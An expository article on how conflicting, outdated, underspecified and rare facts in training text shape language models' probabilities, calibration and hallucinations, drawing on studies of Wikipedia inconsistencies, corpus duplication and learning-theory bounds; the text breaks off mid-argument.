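# Ambiguous ground truth in training text and what language models learn from it

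## Why some questions have no single answer in training text

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, mostly from the web. The people who wrote this text contradict one another, copy each other's mistakes, leave outdated pages online, and never write down most of what happens. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists conflicting and outdated information in training data among the sources of uncertainty in a model's output.

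A question has ground-truth ambiguity when the training text gives it no single stable answer. A model can still answer such a question, usually in fluent and specific terms, partly because the basic training procedure makes no reference to truth.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Often a question has a true answer that the training text obscures. The clearest case is when sources conflict. Suppose a minor novelist's birth year appears as year A in 70 per cent of mentions, year B in 20 per cent and year C in 10 per cent. She was born in only one year, so at least two of the three are wrong.

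Some questions have more than one answer in training text because the correct answer changed over time. Pages from before September 2022 name Elizabeth II as the British monarch, and later pages name Charles III. The question has a correct answer for any given date, but most sentences do not include a date, and older text may outnumber newer text for years.

Widely repeated errors are worse, because most mentions may be wrong. Many pages falsely state, for example, that people use only a tenth of their brains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases "garbage in, garbage out", because large corpora contain many factual errors and a base model may reproduce them. A base model is one that has finished its first training on text, called pretraining, but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant.

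Some facts, such as a private person's birthday, appear in the text once or never. Most of these are arbitrary facts that no one could work out from a rule or pattern, so one has to have read them somewhere. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through successive stages of training and found that the model recalled frequently written facts more reliably than rare ones.

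An underspecified question has no single true answer until somebody supplies the missing detail. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "When did the series The Office end?", which has one correct answer for the British series and another for the American one. One reading may be more likely than another. For example, a question about the face on the ten-dollar bill usually concerns the American note, though Canada and Australia also have dollars. Some ambiguity goes unnoticed because the readings share an answer, as when one building is the world's tallest by two different criteria.

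The number of correct answers to a question does not depend on the model, but a given model may be able to produce only some of them. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question that fits more than one film. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film can answer only "Scarlett Johansson." A model may therefore give a single confident answer to an ambiguous question because it never learned the other answers.

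Disputed matters are the hardest to classify. People who agree on every relevant fact still disagree about whether capital punishment is just, and no document could settle the question. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have true answers at all. A dispute about what happened, such as who fired the first shot in a battle, does have an answer, even if nobody alive knows it. The kinds also overlap. The question about the monarch is both out of date and underspecified, because it doesn't give the year.

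### What the training loss rewards

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some preceding text, called the context, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook, shows how a model can answer questions this way. If the context contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and ends with a sign that an answer comes next, "Charles" should get a high probability. When the model runs again with "Charles" added to the context, "Darwin" should follow.

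Suppose the context about the novelist ends in "was born in", and each year is one token. During training, the software computes a penalty for each prediction, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) notes that the choice of base makes no difference as long as it stays the same.

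A model that assigns the three years probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent has a loss of 0.36 nats when the text has A, 1.61 when it has B and 2.30 when it has C. Weighted by how often each year occurs, the average loss is 0.80 nats per answer. A model that assigns 98, 1 and 1 per cent has a loss of only 0.02 nats when the text has A but 4.61 when it has B or C, which averages about 1.40. Moving one percentage point from A to B would lower that average to 1.26.

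The same arithmetic holds in general. Write p for the distribution of answers in the text after a given context and q for the model's distribution. Then

loss = −Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. H(p), the entropy, measures the spread of answers in the text itself and is out of the model's control; here it is the 0.80 nats. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and for the overconfident model it is 0.59. To see why the minimum lies where it does, consider shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The gain is proportional to p/q for the answer that receives it, the loss to p/q for the answer that gives it up. As long as those ratios differ, some shift lowers the total. They are all equal only when q equals p.

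*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states as a proposition that the true conditional distribution of the corpus minimizes next-word cross-entropy. "True" here means true to the corpus. Suppose that B is the correct year and that a model gave it 98 per cent, with 1 per cent each for A and C. Its loss would be 3.69 nats, far more than that of the model that wrongly settled on A. Frequency matching gives the lowest loss, with each answer assigned the probability with which it occurs in the text in that context.

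*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory documents still tend to prefer the correct answer. It examines why the training objective would favour that answer, even though nothing in its formula directly favours truth.

A real model does not reach the optimum either. Almost every context longer than a few tokens is rare or unique in a corpus, so the model can't rely on counts for that context alone and has to pool evidence across differently worded passages. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) found a further difficulty when they trained a small model, with 4 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of synthetic text whose next-word distributions they knew exactly. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model fitted those with many possible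 continuations less well than those with few, consistently erring by giving probability to words that never followed in the data.

The difficulty is partly that training shows the model one sampled continuation at a time, never the full distribution. When Zucchet and his co-authors trained on the full distribution instead, the fit improved for ambiguous contexts and hardly changed for the others. A comparison of two OLMo-2 models suggested the same, though it used the larger model as a rough proxy for the real distribution of language. Training therefore pushes a model toward 70/20/10, but an actual model would probably put a little probability on years that no source has given.

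### From probabilities to one answer

A user normally sees one answer, and the decoding method determines which. Sampling draws an answer at random according to the probabilities. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. A temperature setting, T, changes the probabilities used in sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are squared to give 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which rescale to about 91, 7 and 2 per cent. Temperatures below 1 therefore bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, while temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

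| Decoding of the 70/20/10 distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding removes the sources' disagreement from the output, although it remains in the probabilities. This is appropriate if the aim is to agree with the text as often as possible. Always answering A matches a randomly chosen mention 70 per cent of the time, while sampling at temperature 1 matches it only 54 per cent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). The central argument of *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) is that estimating a distribution and predicting a response are different tasks with different ideal outputs, and that people who read probabilities off a language model often confuse the two.

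The context matters as much as the decoding. Suppose that 20 of every 100 mentions of the novelist's birth year are in passages that cite the civil register, and that 15 of these give B, 4 give A and 1 gives C. That leaves 66 mentions of A, 5 of B and 9 of C in the other 80. After a context that cites the register, a model minimises its loss by assigning 20% to A, 75% to B and 5% to C. After any other context, the best split is about 83%, 6% and 11%. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of context has an average loss of 0.60 nats, against 0.80 for one that does not, so training favours learning any signs of the source in the text, which could include a footnote style, a date or the tone of a fan page.

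The wording of a question acts as a cue in the same way, which is one reason two phrasings of the same question can get different answers. The model has learned what passages citing the register tend to contain, and it would have learned this equally well if the register were wrong, so using these cues does not amount to assessing which sources are reliable.

### Why 70 per cent of mentions is not a 70 per cent chance

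The model's 70 per cent is not the probability that A is right, because the text is not a fair sample of the facts. The same split, with 70 writers in a hundred giving A and 20 giving B, can favour either year depending on how the writers got their dates. If each writer checked the records independently, and was more likely to be right than to settle on any particular wrong year, A is almost certainly right. If the 70 copied one careless obituary while the 20 consulted the register, B is more likely to be right.

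People also choose what to write about. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green; the usual explanation is that people rarely write that a banana is yellow. Their running example is a coin biased towards heads. A model that completes sentences about the coin reproduces how often people write "heads", while a good predictor of the flips says heads every time, and neither gives the coin's actual bias. When a user wants the probability of an event, they think the sound method is to have the model state one in words or numbers.

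Probabilities are calibrated when they match actual frequencies. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) borrows the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain. This is a modest requirement, because a forecaster can meet it by giving the annual average chance of rain every morning, which doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

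A language model's probabilities can match how often claims appear in its training text without matching how often those claims are true. The 70/20/10 model is perfectly calibrated to the text. Whether it is calibrated to the truth depends on how often the majority year is correct across many people with records like the novelist's. If that year is correct for 90 per cent of them, the 70 per cent the model gives it is too low; if it is correct for only 40 per cent, the model's figure is too high.

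Pretraining pushes towards the first sort of calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that if scaling all of a model's higher probabilities up or down together would reduce the loss, then training has not finished. They also reprint a chart in which GPT-4, before its later training, was well calibrated against correct answers on multiple-choice questions. This is probably a favourable case, since the written record on exam material mostly agrees with the answer key, and we can infer little from it about the novelist.

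One fact can be written in many ways, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information rather than individual tokens. Trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it, were calibrated token by token but produced mostly gibberish.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, or three

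Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even after more training on the same kind of data, because several answers really occur. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Nahum and colleagues argue that the two call for different responses in practice. The model should ask a clarifying question in the case of *The Office*, but search or hedge when the question is clear and it lacks the fact.

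The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show that accepted formal definitions contradict each other. When a learner has only two hypotheses left, that an event is certain or that it is impossible, one school calls its epistemic uncertainty maximal because the hypotheses disagree completely, and another calls it close to minimal because only two remain. They also report that the standard estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were almost perfectly correlated on image classifiers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly finds that the common measures for language models do not separate the two kinds, even in combination.

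*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an extra feature may reduce uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. In the birth-year example, the citation of the register is such a feature.

Uncertainty about the novelist's birth year is aleatoric when the task is to predict the next mention, since writers really do give three different years. It is epistemic when the task is to determine when she was born, because that is a fact the model lacks. Yet another billion web pages with the same 70/20/10 split would not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the answer to one question, but all the training data come from a different question, where the labels are random however the coin lands. No amount of that data reveals anything about the coin, though a single observation from the first question would reveal how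 it landed. Young concludes that one cannot call uncertainty reducible without specifying the data that would reduce it, and distinguishes uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The novelist's birth year is an example of the second kind if the register itself never got into the corpus.

### Specific answers from empty text

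In the cases so far, the text contained candidate answers. Suppose instead that no page gives a birth year for some other novelist. The model must still assign probabilities to what comes after "was born in", and in the many thousands of times it has seen that phrase with other names, a year nearly always followed. Admissions of ignorance are rare. Kalai and Vempala remark that a sentence breaking off to say "never mind, I have no idea" is an unlikely continuation, because published text rarely contains such retractions. If one in a hundred passages of this type says that the year is unknown, a model that matches those frequencies will give about a 1 per cent probability to saying so.

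The other 99 per cent of the probability goes to years, and the model can often infer a likely period from the rest of the context. If novelists who first published in the 1990s were mostly born within one 25-year span, spreading the probability evenly over that span gives each year 4 per cent and a loss of 3.22 nats, compared with 4.61 for spreading it over a century. Learning typical values therefore lowers the loss even when the model knows nothing about the individual. A year drawn from this distribution is plausible and in the right format, but it is wrong about 24 times in 25. Kalai and Vempala use this observation to derive a lower bound on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, for facts of this kind.

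Released models behave much as the account predicts, though they have also had further training, which often rewards guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chat systems for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, each with a year. None was correct, though all were reasonable titles for a thesis in his field.

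A single answer doesn't show whether the model gave that year 70 per cent of the probability or 4 per cent. Repeated sampling can show the difference, because the model would give year A about seven times in ten for the first novelist and a range of years for the second. Greedy decoding can't, because it returns the same year every time for each novelist.

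## Conflicts, outdated statements and rare facts in real corpora

The 70/20/10 split for the novelist's birth year is a made-up example. Measuring a real split would require finding every passage in a corpus that is relevant to a fact and checking which ones disagree, and nobody has done that for a web-scale corpus. Researchers have come closest with Wikipedia, which is small enough to search thoroughly and is routinely included in training data. Its editors try to keep it consistent, so contradictions are probably more common on the web at large.

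### Contradictions within Wikipedia

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the 1 November 2024 version of English Wikipedia. Each fact was a short statement that gave one piece of information and made sense on its own. They counted a fact as inconsistent if anything else in the encyclopedia contradicted it. To find contradictions, they built CLAIRE, a program that uses a language model to search Wikipedia repeatedly, distinguish people and places that share a name, and score how likely each fact is to be inconsistent. CLAIRE flagged 44 of the 700 facts, and a manual check confirmed 23 of those as inconsistent.

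An estimated 3.3 per cent of the encyclopedia's facts are inconsistent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 5.0 per cent, or between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts. Semnani and colleagues call the estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions, and it probably did. In a separate test on facts labelled by people, CLAIRE scored the inconsistent fact higher in only about 75 per cent of pairs of one inconsistent and one consistent fact, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

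The labelled facts came from a second collection of 955, of which 331 (35 per cent) were inconsistent. The team had filtered a pool of 89,300 facts for likely contradictions, so the collection is more useful for showing what contradictions look like than how common they are. More than half of the 331 were disagreements about numbers, and in 42 per cent of those the two numbers differed by one, often in a date. Only 15 per cent were direct denials or different answers to a question that has a single answer.

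Some contradictions take arithmetic to find. The article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives the age of his colleague Lúcio Costa in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, which would make him 34. A model can learn both statements without the two competing, because the age and the birth date follow different contexts. A split like the novelist's requires two pages to complete the same sentence differently. The share of Wikipedia facts with that kind of conflict is therefore likely to be smaller than the share with any contradiction.

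The rate also depends on what people agree to call a contradiction. One article puts New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money, and another puts it at $1.70. The annotators didn't count this as a contradiction, since the first article may have rounded. The paper's figures by topic range from 17.7 per cent for history to 5.6 per cent for mathematics, but they are hard to interpret. CLAIRE flagged 6.3 per cent of the whole sample, and four of the five topic figures quoted are well above that, so they can't all be rates of confirmed contradiction.

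Semnani and colleagues ran the same analysis on FEVEROUS, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia. For 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported, another part of Wikipedia contained contrary evidence, so the label depended on which article the annotator had read. None of these figures shows how many passages are on each side. A birth year that is correct in thirty articles and wrong in one table counts the same as a birth year on which the articles are evenly divided, though a model would learn very different answer distributions from the two cases.

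There is less evidence for text outside Wikipedia. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that 25 per cent of unambiguous factual questions put to Google bring up conflicting evidence. This much higher figure is not comparable with the 3.3 per cent, because a search returns pages from several sites with no common editor, and one conflicting page is enough to put the question in the conflicting group.

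### Copies in web corpora

Audits of web corpora have mostly measured duplication, not how often documents contradict each other. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama, which are openly available and have been used to train well-known models. About half of the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. Low-quality and machine-generated text was also common.

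Each copy of a document counts as another mention in training, so an error in one obituary is repeated many times if many sites repost it. The amount of duplication varies considerably between corpora. *Zyda-2* (2024), a paper on a newer corpus, grouped the duplicates in several open collections into clusters and found few in Dolma-CC, whose makers had already removed duplicates across the whole collection. DCLM still had one cluster of nearly a million documents, apparently advertising, that had passed its quality filter. The large clusters were generally repeated advertisements and licence templates, and few people will ask a model about their contents.

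Deduplication software compares strings, so it leaves a reworded obituary in place. It also tends to miss successive versions of the same page.

### Old versions of the same page

Developers usually give a cutoff date for a model, meaning the date when they stopped gathering training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models match the text of that date. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower when the model finds the text more predictable. They averaged perplexity over the pages for each month and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

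Models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia and GPT-J, had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that was deliberately included in the Pile three times. The RedPajama models had the lowest perplexity on versions from around the middle of 2019, even though their corpus contains a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text. They searched it for documents resembling each Wikipedia page and matched each document to the monthly version of the page that differed from it by the fewest edits. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many corpora draw on. A Common Crawl release from 2023 contains versions of pages going back to 2016.

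Two versions that differ only in citation numbers or spacing can both get through deduplication. The Falcon models' web corpus left out Wikipedia's own site, but the model trained on that corpus alone still fitted Wikipedia text from around January 2020 best, because other sites had copied it. Deduplication can even move the effective cutoff earlier. This happened when Pythia's developers trained a version on a deduplicated Pile, which no longer had the deliberate repetition of the March 2020 copy.

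An effective cutoff applies to one source of text rather than to a whole model. For the models tested, perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, about when their web data ended. LLaMA was among the models with a lagging Wikipedia cutoff, as it best fitted versions from somewhere between 2017 and 2020 even though its training data included a copy from August 2022. Cutoffs presumably differ between topics too, since sites copy pages at different times, but the curves became erratic when the team used only 50 pages.

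Low perplexity on an old version of a page doesn't prove that a model will state the old fact, because the method measures fit to the whole page, and most of a page stays the same from month to month. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers of later models may have weighted their text differently. But the counts from RedPajama don't depend on any model, and they make it likely that, for many questions, the outdated answer appears more often in such a corpus than the current one.

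### Questions that need a date, a place or a reading

Old text is harmless where the answer has not changed. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) had three annotators judge whether the answer to a benchmark question depended on when or where the question was asked, and required at least two to agree. About 16.5 per cent of questions in NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, had answers that depended on time or place. Across the four datasets they examined, between 10 and roughly 30 per cent of questions had answers that change over time. The previous answer had often lasted only about a year, although some had lasted much longer.

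Their dataset has a higher share of such questions because they deliberately added more. Questions whose answers depend on place, however, are probably more common in real searches than in benchmarks, because annotators tend to reject a question such as "When was the last time states were created?" as unclear. The answer is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi also found that even when systems of that time looked up passages in an updated Wikipedia, they were about 15 percentage points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since their training data was collected.

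*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael et al., 2020) examined 14,042 NQ-Open questions for every kind of ambiguity. Paid workers searched Wikipedia, listed all the plausible answers to a question and rewrote the question to fit each one. For the development and test sets, two workers did this separately and a third reviewed the results. They found more than one answer for 51 per cent of the development questions and 56 per cent of the test questions. The training set figure was 47 per cent, probably because only one worker looked at each question and missed more answers. The test set contains extra difficult questions by design, so 51 per cent is probably the best estimate for ordinary searches of this type.

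In a random sample of 100 items from the development set, the ambiguity had these sources. One question can have more than one.

| What the question leaves open | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season in which two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry: informally in season 5, legally in season 7 |
| Which property | 27% | The number of episodes in a season, with or without a special |
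| Which person or thing | 23% | The career statistics of Clay Matthews, a name shared by two American footballers |
| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings a song: the group or its lead singer |
| What time | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during a given period |

Some of these would trouble few users. The workers recorded two release dates for the first Harry Potter film, 4 November 2001 for its London premiere and 16 November for cinemas, and most people asking would want the second. The count also rises with search effort. Two workers searching independently often produced different lists, with average agreement of about 61 on a scale of 0 to 100. Agreement between the researchers and the workers on a sample of reviewed answers was much higher, at 89.

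Researchers still use this dataset to test whether a model's uncertainty reflects a question's ambiguity. It also allows a rough comparison between ambiguity in questions and conflict in text. When Semnani and colleagues turned its questions and answers into statements, 4.0 per cent of the examples contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. For questions that people type into a search engine, a missing detail therefore seems many times more common than a contradiction in Wikipedia. Conversations with chatbots may be different, because users can write more and add details as they go.

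### Facts that few documents mention

Most facts about most people appear in very few places. Facts that appear exactly once have a special role in the theory of hallucination, but rarity also affects accuracy on facts that appear many more times than that.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to find the named people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question in a trivia benchmark, they counted the documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 per cent of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent of questions with about 10,000.

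The count is imprecise. The researchers read 300 of the counted documents and found that 33 per cent contained enough to answer the question, 27 per cent contained relevant information but not enough to answer it, and 40 per cent were no use.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. This suggests that the models' trend doesn't arise simply because questions about obscure things are harder. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained it again after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. On questions that had few to begin with, both models did poorly and the difference was small.

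The retraining is good evidence that the documents caused the accuracy, but it only compares training with and without them, so it can't separate the effects of correct and incorrect documents. For example, deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes any that are wrong about Dante along with those that are right. A larger crawl may not help much with rare facts, because five corpora collected by different groups largely agreed on which facts were rare, with rank correlations between their counts of 0.87 to 0.97.

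Work with fully open models has since confirmed the main result. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found a roughly linear relationship between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that OLMo recalled it, both across all the languages studied and within individual ones. The relationship appeared early in training and became stronger. *LMEnt* (2025) counts references to an entity rather than occurrences of its name, which gives more accurate frequencies. The model it studied kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, with the largest share learned in the last 20,000 steps. The finished model may therefore have forgotten a fact that is fairly common in the corpus. The model was also more accurate when the text referred to both entities explicitly, so two facts with equal counts are not necessarily equally easy to learn.

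### When two names often appear together

A model may also give an answer that no passage states, because two names often occur together. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the incomplete sentence "Barack Obama was born in". In this example, the place that appears most often with Obama's name is Chicago, where he lived and worked, though he was born in Honolulu. A model that ignores the word "born" and relies on how often each place appears with his name would answer Chicago.

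Retraining models on altered text was too expensive, so the team estimated the effect from existing ones. They drew a graph of what they assumed to influence what, from facts in the world through the text to the prediction, and used it to decide which variables to hold constant. The standard adjustment is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z of Z, and do(X) means setting X by intervention rather than merely observing it. Here X is whether an object is the one that appears most often in the same sentences as the subject, Y is whether the model predicts it, and Z is the number of sentences they share, in five bands. The calculation therefore compares a subject's most frequent companion with its next most frequent one within the same band, and averages over the bands. The prompts included some for which the companion was probably wrong. For the browser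 Safari, whose name occurs most often with Apple, one such prompt was that Safari "was sold to" a company to be filled in.

Elazar and colleagues tested 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing a text. For BERT-base, they estimated that being the object found most often with the subject raised an object's chance of being predicted by 18.5 percentage points. Being the object found most often with the phrase, whatever the subject, raised it by 12.4 points. Having the exact sentence in the training text raised it by only 3.0 points. Results for the larger BERT were similar. These estimates hold only if no unmeasured factor influences both the counts and the predictions, an assumption that Elazar and colleagues say cannot be tested from the data.

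Later evidence from OLMo fits the view that shared mentions matter most. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) scored how closely the model's internal representation of a relation, such as that between a company and its chief executive, approximates a linear mapping. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur together, but only at 0.66 with the subject's frequency and 0.59 with the object's. Kandpal and colleagues had found something similar for accuracy. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either entity alone no longer predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

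The frequency of a single name can itself be a useful cue. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo's training text. A few, including the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less. On logarithmic scales, a country's mentions correlated with its area at 0.62, so a model that has learned no areas could often pick the larger of two countries by choosing the one that appeared more often in its training text. Accuracy on such questions overstates how much geography the model has learned, and the model will tend to be wrong about large countries that people seldom write about.

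### Popular falsehoods

A model that imitates its training text will tend to repeat common misconceptions found there. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and finance, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models fit their training text more closely, including its false beliefs.

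The questions were deliberately difficult, so the 58 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a model repeats a falsehood in ordinary use. The explanation is also inferred from the models' answers, without a count of how often the training text states each false belief and how often it corrects it. Web pages that mention a myth often do so to debunk it. The trend with size was found in models from 2021 and earlier. Developers have since come to rely much more on post-training, which can change how a model answers such questions without changing the text it first learned from.

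### Counting without the training text

Counting how often something appears in a model's training text requires access to that text, which the developers of the leading models do not publish, so researchers have usually substituted a public corpus. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a smaller collection of web pages, and put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty. Elazar and colleagues could not get the original training data for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, so they trained their own version on text they had. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) took entity counts from Dolma, the corpus associated with OLMo, and also applied them to Llama and Qwen models, whose training data overlaps with Dolma to an unknown extent.

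The high correlations between public corpora make it reasonable to use one to judge which facts are rare in a model's training data. They are weaker support for using one to judge which facts are contested, because two corpora could mention a novelist equally often but differ in how often they give each birth year for her. If a developer trains on licensed books or on text written by other models, a public crawl won't reveal what is in that material.

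Even an open corpus is easier to search for strings than for claims. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama to test whether phrase counts help predict which outputs are hallucinated. The index is a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text, and the number of steps needed to look up a phrase grows only with the logarithm of the corpus's length. It can almost instantly count how often a year follows the novelist's name, but someone still has to read the passages to find out whether they assert the year, correct it or refer to a book's publication.

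Studies based on counts of mentions in natural text also have difficulty separating the effect of frequency from that of conflict. Facts with many mentions concern well-known subjects, appear in many wordings and have more chances to be misstated. When accuracy rises with the number of documents, agreement among the documents may also be rising or falling. Separating the two effects would require text in which the total number of mentions stays fixed while the share giving each answer varies.

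*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that changes relative frequency directly. It further trains existing models on a 4,000-sentence corpus that links 50 pairs of fictional people to certain keywords. Every run starts from the same checkpoint, and the runs differ only in how often the sentences link each person to the keywords. The test prompt gives biographies of both people in a pair, each mentioning the same institution, and asks a question that only one of them fits. The institution doesn't help identify the right person, yet changing how often the training text linked it to each person could shift the model's preference. This is causal evidence that relative frequency matters, at least in further training. But the experiment varied how often names and keywords appeared together, not how many passages gave rival answers to the same question.

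## What learning theory predicts

The number of facts that appear exactly once in a corpus is a rough guide to how many similar facts are missing from it. Kalai and Vempala used this to prove that a base model that fits its training text well must state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues later generalised the result. Both proofs come from learning theory, which studies what any training method can achieve with a given amount of data, so they don't depend on the type of neural network.

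### Facts the corpus has missed

Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about who ate what, when, where and why. These details are arbitrary facts, because no rule predicts what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose that 20 per cent of new posts state something that isn't in the training text. A model whose probabilities match the distribution of such posts must then give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements absent from that text. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones, and false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of the 20 per cent goes to falsehoods.

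The argument depends on an estimate of how much probability belongs to unseen facts, and the usual estimate comes from an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose somebody draws 1,000 facts at random, with repeats allowed, and 200 of them occur exactly once. If they then set aside one of the 1,000 draws at random, the chance that its fact doesn't occur among the other 999 is 200 in 1,000. The next draw is in almost the same position, so about 20 per cent of the probability belongs to facts not yet seen. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, and the share of draws that occur once is its Good-Turing estimate.

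The 20 per cent is a share of the draws, not of the distinct facts. If the other 800 draws were all repeats of 40 famous birthdays, 200 of the 240 distinct facts, or 83 per cent, would occur once, but the estimate would still be 20 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala's result has this form:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Miscalibration is the gap between the model's probabilities and those of the text, after averaging over statements to which the model gives about the same probability. The corrections shrink as the corpus grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. The result assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the text contains no falsehoods, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The bound can't be made much higher in general, because a model that memorises every fact in the text and spreads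 the missing mass evenly over all unseen statements is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the share of facts seen once.

The rate should therefore vary with the type of fact. If half of all posts about lunch occur only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunch. References to publications usually occur more than once, because most papers also appear in their authors' CVs and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggest limited model capacity as a possible reason that models often do. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer.

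### From classifying text to generating it

The 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues covers questions as well as unprompted text, and it treats "I don't know" as a valid answer. It starts with a finite set of plausible strings, each either valid or an error. A statement of someone's birthday is valid if the date is right and an error if it is wrong. Misspellings and wrong letter counts are errors too, so the argument covers more than hallucination. V is the set of valid strings, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The error rate, err, is the total probability that the model gives to strings in E.

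Kalai and colleagues relate this error rate to a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels a string as valid or invalid. Half of the test strings come from the same distribution as the training text, which contains only valid strings, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random from E. The classifier's error rate on this test is err_iiv.

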